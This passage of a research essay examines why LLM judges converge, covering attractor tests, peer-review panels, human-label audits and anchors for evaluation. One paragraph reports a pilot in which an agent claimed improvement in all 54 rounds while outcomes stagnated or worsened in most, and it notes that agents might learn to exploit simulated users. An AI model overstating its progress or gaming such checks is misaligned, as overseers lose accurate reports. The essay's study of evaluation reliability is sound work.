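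Researchers can try to remove the agreement that arises because some items are easy and others hard. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper covering 27,842 test items, reports a median chance-adjusted agreement between models of 0.498. After an adjustment for difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. Kohli found a similar drop after shuffling errors among items of comparable difficulty. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, whereas an adjustment like Zinner's estimates it from the models' own results. A misconception that every model shares then counts as difficulty, so the adjustment removes it too.

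### Tests that separate the explanations

Researchers can learn more by intervening. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it acts alone. "Push" means retraining settled judges towards a different standard and then letting the field carry on as before.

| Why judges agree | Start from different standards | Push the standard away | Cut the feedback channel | Replace the judge | Error against fresh human judgments |
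|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are right | Judges meet only if they get evidence of quality | It returns only with such evidence | Agreement stays | Another accurate judge agrees | Low and steady |
| Same training data | Judges stay apart | It stays where it was pushed | Agreement stays | Agreement falls if the new judge's training differs | Steady, in one direction |
| They copy one another | Judges meet at a point that depends on the starts | Other judges follow a pushed one | Agreement drops as soon as verdicts are hidden | The new judge joins the group | No steady trend |
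| They no longer discriminate | Judges stay apart | It stays where it was pushed | Agreement stays | A more discerning judge disagrees | High wherever quality varies |
| A loop pulled them together | Judges meet at the same standard | It returns over several generations | Movement stops, but past agreement stays | The endpoint moves if it came from that judge | Moves towards a fixed level |

Copying and a loop both make judges agree more, so the first test cannot distinguish them unless researchers run several groups. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites an experiment by Pier and colleagues on panels that reviewed grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. Copying would be expected to produce this pattern, because each group settles on a view that depends on its members. A single attractor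 would also have brought the panels closer to each other.

Researchers can also distinguish copying from learning by cutting the channel through which one judge's verdicts reach another. If a judge copies the verdicts it is shown, hiding them ends the agreement at once. If it was trained on earlier verdicts, their influence remains in its weights, so it will keep agreeing with the other judges after the training stops. But if researchers then shift its standard, the standard will stay where they put it.

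A loop with two attractors can fail some of these tests. In the copying model with two styles, early history determined which attractor a field reached. If judges behaved the same way, those with different starting standards would end up in two groups, and a standard would return to its earlier value after a small push but not after a large one. A researcher who tried only large pushes would wrongly conclude that there was no attractor.

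The explanations can also combine. Shared training data may give judges a common preference, and a loop may then move their standards towards it. The most useful test here is to replace the judge with a model from another family. If the endpoint stays the same, the preference is not limited to one family.

### A true consensus can also be an attractor

Suppose judges with access to a calculator learn arithmetic from an answer key that contains mistakes. They find where the key conflicts with the calculator and correct the mistakes, and the judges they train do the same. Correct arithmetic is an attractor of this loop because the judges reach it whatever key they start from, and return to it if someone pushes them towards a wrong answer.

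The same point holds generally in the pull model, because its slope depends on the anchor weight and the strength of the pull, but not on the human standard h or the models' preference p. Judges therefore converge at the same speed and return from a push in the same way whether p equals h or is far from it. The first two tests can establish that an attractor exists, but researchers have to measure its distance from the human standard to find out whether it is biased.

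This is why the last column of the table matters. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that models, task generators and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance on independent criteria stagnates or declines. A falling disagreement rate among the evaluators would not distinguish that case from a healthy loop.

Researchers also have to choose which human raters to compare a judge with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) correlates one set of model scores for 1,600 news summaries with the ratings of two separate groups, three experts and five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers rated once, while the experts rated twice and could see one another's first scores before the second round. The experts may therefore agree partly because they copied one another, and a judge that matches them better than it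 matches the crowdworkers may be matching the outcome of a discussion. A study of drift needs independent raters, and the same kind of rater in every generation, because a change of raters could otherwise look like a change in the judge.

### Attractors in chains of text

Researchers have looked for attractors mostly in texts that models rewrite again and again. In the telephone-game study, the line that Perez and colleagues fitted to each text property has the form

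$$\text{final} = I + s\times\text{initial}.$$

Suppose the fitted line is final = 3 + 0.4 × initial. A text that starts at 0 ends at 3, and one that starts at 10 ends at 7. The fixed point solves x = 3 + 0.4x, so it is 3/0.6 = 5. For a line with intercept I and slope s, Perez and colleagues call the fixed point, I/(1 − s), the attractor's position and 1 − s, here 0.6, its strength. Strength is the fraction of the initial differences between texts that disappears, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If the line also holds for a second chain that starts where the first one ended, the two texts move from 3 and 7 to 4.2 and 5.8.

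Attraction was strongest when models were told to continue a text, weaker when they were told to take inspiration from it, and weakest when they were told to rephrase it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than positivity, difficulty or length.

Measurement noise can produce the same line without any attraction. Imagine texts whose true positivity never changes, and an instrument that adds a random error to each measurement. A text that scores 10 at the start has probably had a lucky error, so its next score will tend to be lower. A text that scores 0 will tend to score higher the next time. The slope of the fitted line is

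$$s = \frac{\text{variance of the true values}}{\text{variance of the true values} + \text{variance of the errors}}.$$

If the true values have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 6, the slope is 0.4. If the average is 5, the intercept is 3. The fitted line is again final = 3 + 0.4 × initial, with an apparent attractor at 5, even though no text's true value has changed.

True attraction makes the slope fall as a chain gets longer, while noise gives the same slope after one rewrite as after fifty. Attraction also narrows the spread of the values unless new variation replaces what is lost. Researchers can measure the noise directly by scoring several light rewordings of each starting text.

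Perez and colleagues checked their method by estimating each attractor's position from the first ten generations and comparing it with the texts after fifty. This check cannot rule out noise, because noise would put the fixed point at the average both times. Some of their results can't be explained by noise, however. Toxicity scores collapsed into a narrow peak near 0, which noise cannot cause, and text length has no measurement noise because a program counts characters without error. The evidence is weakest for positivity under rephrasing, where the spread of values changed little. The study scored positivity with a tool that relies on word lists, so replacing a word with a synonym could change the score without changing the tone.

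The same error can arise when researchers measure how strict LLM judges are. If they group judges by a noisy first measurement, the strictest judges will seem more lenient when measured again and the most lenient will seem stricter, whether or not there is a feedback loop.

### Cycles, debates and closed groups

Wang, Li and colleagues measured the two-step cycle in repeated paraphrasing by comparing each version with the one from two rounds before. Their score is 1 minus the average difference in characters, so exact alternation scores 1. Among six of the models, scores for English sentences ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. One sentence about the filibuster alternated between openings such as "In this way" and "In this manner".

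A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the evidence for a cycle is that neighbouring versions were less alike. Polishing a text or translating it back and forth gave similar results, with scores of 0.86 and 0.87.

The runs in which four models took turns are a version of the replacement test. Because the cycle persisted, its cause is probably something the models share. The study did not test whether different starting points lead to the same cycle. Such a test would need to start from several wordings of the same sentence, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, and sentences about different subjects should therefore never converge.

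Conversations between models appear to settle into patterns that differ from one model to another. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs drawn from seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and also had models debate copies of themselves. They used a separate program to turn each reply into 384 numbers that represent its content and style, then subtracted each topic's average to compare replies across topics. When models debated copies of themselves, different models' debates started with similar numbers and grew less alike over time.

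To show that the models' final replies occupied separate regions, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between one model's final replies and the nearest other model's by the spread of the first model's own replies. They treat a value above 1 as evidence of separation, and all eight models in their results exceed it. But this value can never be below 1. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the two models' spreads (average squared distances from their own centres) and D is the distance between the centres, the score equals

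$$\frac{W_A + W_B + D^2}{W_A}.$$

Two models with equal spreads and the same centre would score 2. The reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of the eight are below 2. The regions may still be separate, because points in 384 dimensions can be widely spread and hardly overlap, but this score cannot show that they are. Repeated runs give better evidence, because they returned to similar regions with different random seeds. The separation also persisted when neither side had to argue for or against anything.

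When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's usual region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners towards habits such as commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily. The endpoint of a conversation therefore depends on which models take part. If judges in a panel discussion behaved this way, the panel's verdict might depend on the judge that shifts least.

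*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of models that received no outside input. Three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds without a topic or a goal. Across 15 runs with five models, the vocabulary kept growing but the meaning changed little. The average distance in meaning between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was only 0.19, where 0 means no measured difference in meaning. Human discussions on Reddit ranged more widely than model conversations matched for topic and length.

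Thirteen attempts to make the conversations more varied failed, including mixing models from different families and training a model for variety. In one attempt, which was similar to the push test, the researchers injected unrelated material into the conversation every 30 rounds, and this did not reliably increase the variety of meaning. That result is consistent with the conversation returning after each push, but it is an average over the whole run, so it does not show the return directly.

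Staying near the start is also weak evidence of an attractor, because a system that barely moves will stay close to wherever it begins. Kong, Lai and colleagues also found that independent runs were close to each other, but the runs all began from the same instructions, so this does not show that different starting points converge. A single model that kept reading its own output showed the same early movement and slowdown, so conversation between models may not be necessary for the effect.

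None of these experiments tests evaluation yet. In them a text changes, whereas in a judging loop a judge's standard or a set of competing systems would change. No model issues verdicts that decide which text survives, and no later model learns from the results. The experiments also have no human standard, so they can show at most that an endpoint is "narrow" or "repetitive".

### Reviewers who read one another's reviews

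*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Yuxiang Wei, Jonas Mueller and colleagues, 3 December 2026) studies actual verdicts. The researchers had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. The process followed the usual stages of peer review: independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, a discussion among reviewers, and a decision by an area chair, the senior reviewer in charge of a paper. At each stage, the researchers compared the models with the recorded human judgments.

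A single model agreed with human reviewers about as well as another person did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would, which is close to Kohli's result for nine judges. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Together, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses people raised.

The models' shared errors persisted through the later stages. *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models' ratings converged after they had read each other's reviews, but did not become more consistent with human ratings.

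Convergence should normally help if reviewers make different mistakes, but correlated errors limit the gain, as they did for Kohli's panel. If individual ratings came no closer to the human ratings, the reviewers probably had little to correct in each other, or moved toward a less accurate rating as often as toward a more accurate one.

A combination of two of the five explanations, common training and copying, fits this pattern. The models shared errors before they saw one another's reviews, so copying cannot have caused those errors, but common training could have. The later convergence looks like copying. Wei, Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

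Another comparison in the study is harder to interpret because the conference based its real decisions on human reviews. Nine models acted as area chairs, and all nine contradicted the real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human ones. Anyone who reads the same reviews as the original area chair is more likely to reach the same decision, whether or not those reviews are better.

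When an AI panel's ratings differ from human ratings, the panel could be biased or the human reviewers could have missed something, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with an unusually good set of reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. They also cite a comparison of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

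The peer-review study does not test for an attractor across generations, because its models did not learn from their verdicts and nobody revised a paper to score better and resubmitted it. Researchers could still apply the first test from the table to the discussion stage by giving the same panel harsh opening reviews in one run and generous ones in another, then checking whether the panel reaches the same rating.

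### A complete experiment on judges

An experiment on the full loop could focus on length, the most likely shared bias. Researchers would collect 1,000 pairs of answers that people consider equally good, with one answer in each pair longer. A judge's standard would be the percentage of pairs in which it picks the longer answer, so the human standard would be 50%. Researchers would keep the pairs fixed, exclude them from training, and show each judge every pair in both orders.

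The researchers train each first judge to a starting standard of 20%, 50% or 80%. They use base models from two unrelated families and run each combination five times, for 30 runs in each arm. In every generation, a candidate model writes four answers to each of 5,000 requests, the judge picks the best, and the next candidate trains on the picks. The judge then compares pairs of the new candidate's answers. The researchers train the next judge on these verdicts, starting again from the original base model. The judges' prompts never include earlier verdicts, so a judge cannot copy them while it evaluates.

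The three arms differ only in how the judge changes. The predictions below are for the gap after ten generations between the judges that started at 20% and those that started at 80%. The middle column assumes that each judge's standard moves a fifth of the way towards a common preference.

| Arm | With a pull towards one standard | With no pull |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge learns from its predecessor | 6 points | 60 points |
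| Each judge learns from the first judge | 48 points | 60 points |
| The first judge stays in place | 60 points | 60 points |

The second arm has as much retraining as the first but no chain from judge to judge, so it shows how much movement a single round of training causes. In the third arm, only the candidates adapt, so any change in the gap is measurement error. Because the researchers assign the starting standards, they can compare group averages, and noise in individual measurements cannot look like convergence.

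After ten generations, the researchers make two copies of each run in the first arm. They push the judge in one copy 20 points away from its current standard, switch the other copy to the other family's base model, and run the original and both copies for five more generations. With the same pull as in the table, the pushed judges would end about 7 points from the unpushed ones, and without a pull they would still be 20 points away. If the switched copies move to a new endpoint, the attractor is specific to a model family, and if they stay, the two families share it.

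In every generation, five people also compare 300 pairs of new answers without seeing each other's choices or the judge's. The researchers decide in advance what qualifications these people need. They record how often the judge disagrees with the majority, and how often it does so in favour of the longer answer. They also insert factual errors into 100 good answers to test whether the judge can still tell good answers from bad ones.

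If the judges converged on a standard well above or below 50% and returned to it after the push, and the error grew in the same direction, that would be strong evidence of a biased attractor. If they converged on 50%, that would be evidence of an attractor without a length bias. If the judges that started at 20% and 80% moved further apart, the loop would be reinforcing early differences, and the claim that evaluation settles on one standard would be wrong.

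The attractor claim would fail for these judges if the gap shrank no more in the first arm than in the second and the pushed judges came no closer to the unpushed ones. The experiment cannot rule out a very slow pull, but it can set an upper bound on its strength. If at least 54 of the original 60 points remained after ten generations, the gap would have closed by at most about 1% per generation.

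## Whether human judgments can hold the standard in place

The fourth premise of the argument is that no anchor is strong enough to stop evaluation from moving towards a shared bias. Fresh human judgments are the most widely usable anchor, because qualified people can assess many answers that no program can check. They are central to Dietz's four conditions for a trustworthy LLM judge:

1. The judge is independent of the systems it scores and shares no model family, prompts or training signals with them.
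2. The judge checks narrow criteria that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall grade.
3. The evaluation uses human-made material, such as a list of facts that a good answer contains, which a language model could not guess from the request.
4. People judge the current systems' outputs afresh in every evaluation cycle.

Evaluators can choose the criteria, the material and the audit, but independence depends on what builders put into their systems. Dietz expects that independence to disappear as LLM judges spread.

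Narrow criteria only partly make up for that loss, because they can stop a judge from inventing faults but don't supply facts it lacks. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a judge look for errors in 166 answers that assistants had written from retrieved passages. A written list of requirements reduced false alarms by 3.59 per error-free answer. But in a post hoc analysis, the passages accounted for the whole gain in errors found.

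Material that a model cannot guess is scarce. Dietz and colleagues tested Crucible in a contest where assessors wrote the test questions without a model's help, and they found no other public benchmark of this kind with fully human-written questions. They also compared two of Crucible's reports on one topic by eye. One came from the basic system, and the other came from a version with access to both the assessors' questions and the judge's prompts, which together produced near-perfect scores. The researchers could not agree on which report contained more relevant facts.

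### What builders can copy

Dietz defends human judgment by arguing that builders can copy every other safeguard but cannot install the assessors in a search engine. But builders can train a model on the assessors' past ratings. Arena's reward model shows that such a model can predict voters' rankings closely, and a builder can add one to a system as easily as adding an LLM judge.

Copying human judgments does less harm than copying an LLM judge. A system that predicts an LLM judge perfectly reproduces the judge's errors, which the judge cannot detect, whereas a system that predicts qualified people perfectly meets the human standard by definition. But if the copy differs from the people, a system tuned to it drifts towards answers that the copy overrates. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues in which optimising too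 hard against a reward model lowered the true reward. Only new ratings can expose such a decline. Dietz's claim is therefore right about fresh judgments but too strong for recorded ones.

Some safeguards aim to make a judge's scores less sensitive to bias rather than closer to human judgments. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) measures how far a judge's scores move when an answer's formatting changes. It then compresses the scores and adds random noise, so that such a change has at most a small, chosen probability of moving them by more than a set amount. With four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, the adjusted scores correlated with the originals at 0.61 to 0.99. The guarantee covers only measurable biases on one fixed set of answers. Its reference point is the score the same judge would have given without those biases, which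 Feuer and colleagues acknowledge need not be correct.

### Weaknesses of human raters

People who rate answers may now ask a model what to say. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses this problem in labels from online workers. In the pull model, an anchor weight of 0.5 held the standard at 0.17, on a scale from 0 (the human standard) to 1 (the models' preference). If 30% of the supposedly human judgments came from models with that preference, the standard would settle at 0.42. Relying only on these raters would still leave it at 0.30, so collecting more of the same labels could not bring it back to 0. Whoever collects the labels would have to supervise the raters or recruit others.

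Human raters also make mistakes, but their mistakes overlap less than models' do. Across three sets of items, Kohli estimates that ten people provide as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for nine models. These figures imply an average error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 for people and 0.33 to 0.39 for models. But the comparison favours people because the correct label was whatever most human raters chose, so a misreading shared by most of them would count as correct.

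Human evaluation has practical limits. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that human annotation is slow, and that disagreement between annotators makes results hard to reproduce when evaluation has to run continuously. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, considers human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks, but warns that a different group of experts would give different numbers. Its organisers also lose access to the original experts as new models come out, so each new group would have to rate some of the old answers to keep the results comparable.

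### How many human labels an audit needs

Correcting a judge takes more human data than detecting its bias. In the pull model, keeping the error below 0.1 required an anchor weight of about 0.64. Detection can take much less data. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 15% of answers and passes 5 percentage points more answers than they do. If people and the judge grade the same 300 answers, the developer can estimate that gap to within about 4.3 points, which is just enough to detect it. Netflix's team collected about that many ratings a week.

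Comparing good systems needs more precision. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that agreement rates guarantee very little here. A judge that agrees with the correct labels on 85% of each system's answers could overrate the worse system by 15 points and underrate the better one by 15, reversing any gap smaller than 30 points.

A developer can remove this bias by combining many verdicts with a few human labels. Let $s$ be the human label for an answer (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and $\tilde{s}$ the judge's verdict. The judge alone grades N answers, and both grade another n. The estimate of the system's true score is

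$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde{s}_j).$$

If the judge passes 94% of the large sample, and passes 4 points more than people do on the small one, the estimate is 90%. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts carry little information. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using the same data does better than this version, and that it can reduce the number of human labels by at most a factor of

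$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the human labels for that system. They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement with the correct labels is at least 50% but no higher than the system's own score. In that case the factor is at most 2, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

For a system that is right 90% of the time, estimating its score to within 2 points takes about 860 human labels. Adding a judge whose agreement rate is 90% or lower still leaves at least 430 to collect, and the exact number depends on the type of error the judge makes. A judge that catches every wrong answer but rejects 11% of the right ones has 90% agreement and reduces the number to about 480. A lenient judge that passes 95% of the right answers but catches only 45% of the wrong ones has the same agreement rate and reduces it only to about 710.

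In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. This exception follows from the theory, because the limit rises to 2/ε when the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could save up to three quarters of the labels. Large savings are possible for weak systems and for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. They are least likely for a new model that is better than every available judge.

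The theorem also assumes that the developer knows only what the samples show about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of correct and mistaken passes in its estimate. Reliable outside knowledge of those rates could save more labels, but the rates may change once systems adapt to the judge, and people would then have to check them again. Dorner and colleagues add that their limit applies equally to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the system they grade.

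### Why more judges are not enough

Adding judges from other model families is cheaper than hiring people, and it reduces some kinds of bias. Suppose every judge shares a bias of 10 percentage points towards long answers, and each judge's individual bias typically adds or subtracts another 9. Averaging nine judges whose individual biases are unrelated reduces the individual part to about 3 points but leaves the shared 10 points unchanged.

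Kohli found that a panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.93 independent judges, a lower figure than for the full panel of nine, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Two established ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

Evaluators might use people only to settle the items on which judges disagree. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and those 681 contained about 250 of the majority vote's 280 errors. The other 29 or so were among the 319 unanimous verdicts. These errors matter most for a feedback loop, because training on any judge's verdicts would pass them on to the next model without a person having reviewed them. A human audit therefore has to include a random sample of the unanimous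 verdicts.

### How soon a judge goes out of date

A judge can become less accurate even when no system adapts to it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to judge mathematics answers, using three training methods for each. The training answers came from four weaker models, which solved 17 to 26% of the problems. The judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs written by five stronger models, which solved 42 to 50%. All of these models came out between June 2024 and March 2025.

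All nine judges did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on the same test, so outdated training data caused part of the drop. Some of it could also be because strong models make subtler mistakes. A further experiment tested one of the training methods, and for two of the three models, updating the old judge with new answers worked about as well as training a new one.

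In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were also less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training, by as much as 10.2 points. An audit that adds new systems but keeps its old questions would miss this weakness. Singh and colleagues had answer keys for all their problems, so they could update a judge without human ratings. For essays or advice, people would have to supply the new labels.

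### Feedback from a judge that cannot see the task

Outside information helps only if the judge receives it. Kumar and colleagues tested this in a loop where a model answers, a judge reports faults and the model revises. They used three kinds of tasks: instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or format (IFEval), factual questions (HaluEval QA) and arithmetic problems (GSM8K). After one revision, they scored the answers with automatic checks rather than another LLM judge.

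| Feedback to the model | IFEval: requirements met | HaluEval QA: correct answers | GSM8K: correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the key material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the key material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Faults found by the automatic check | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the judge without the key material received only the response. Its reports led the model to fix 90 requirements and break 331, although the model had the instructions throughout. A system that contains the correct standard can therefore still depart from it if the model gives more weight to a misinformed judge. In a follow-up test, the judge received the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as might happen when those are in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell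 by 8 points.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the cycle three times on a subset of 300 responses. The share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6% and 68.3%. The losses accumulated, but each was smaller than the one before, so these figures show no self-reinforcement. They also don't show a moving standard, because the judge stayed the same.

The effect on the other tasks was less clear. On HaluEval QA, the judge without the source material did no worse than a bare instruction to revise, and on GSM8K the bare instruction lowered the score most. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, feedback without the key material again lowered all three scores, and feedback with it raised all three. Human auditors would presumably need the same material, since a person who reads only a fluent answer cannot tell that it contradicts a source.

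### Other anchors

Some tasks have anchors that do not depend on anybody's opinion of an answer.

| Anchor | Where it exists | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Code with defined behaviour | Faults that no test covers, and readability |
| Proof checkers | Mathematics and formally specified software | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Answer keys | Questions with one right answer | Good answers that differ from the key |
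| Real-world outcomes | Products with users or measurable effects | Slow harms, and faults that users don't notice |
| Frozen external tests | Any task that people have already labelled | New kinds of output, and test items that leak into training data |
| Fresh human judgments | Any task that qualified people can assess | Faults that the raters cannot see |

Answer keys stop working as a fixed standard when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find errors in news summaries. They scored it on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty sentences it flagged and the share of sound ones it left alone. The judge scored 0.77 when given the original article. When it also received a correct summary written by a person, its score fell to 0.62 because it flagged many sound sentences. On factual questions with one right answer, adding the answer to the source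 material raised the judge's score by about 0.05.

Real-world outcomes can catch failures that the work itself doesn't show. Park and Choi had an agent make successive changes whose value depended on simulated users that the agent could not observe. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the outcome stayed the same or got worse. The best judge inside the loop could read the full work, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts, but 44% of the changes it accepted had made the outcome worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a task where success was visible in the work itself, the same judge never accepted a change that made the outcome worse.

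This anchor did not have to be very detailed. When the agent learned only whether the outcome test had accepted its change, it did almost as well on average (110.0) as when it also saw the numbers (113.0). The experiment was a small pilot, and the simulated users could differ from real ones in ways that a capable agent would learn to exploit.

Frozen tests are easy to repeat and good at detecting changes in a judge. *RecurSE* used frozen, human-verified labels to decide when to stop training. But Singh and colleagues' results suggest that a test made of old answers cannot replace the renewed audit.

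No program can decide which of two honest, accurate condolence letters, travel essays or pieces of career advice is better, and outcomes may take years to appear or never become measurable. Many other tasks can be checked only in part. A program can check that a contract summary gives the right dates and sums, but someone has to judge whether an omitted clause matters. Even with code, if a developer keeps only programs that pass their tests and lets an LLM judge choose among them, the tests help ensure correctness, but the judge's bias can still affect the code's length, comments and structure.
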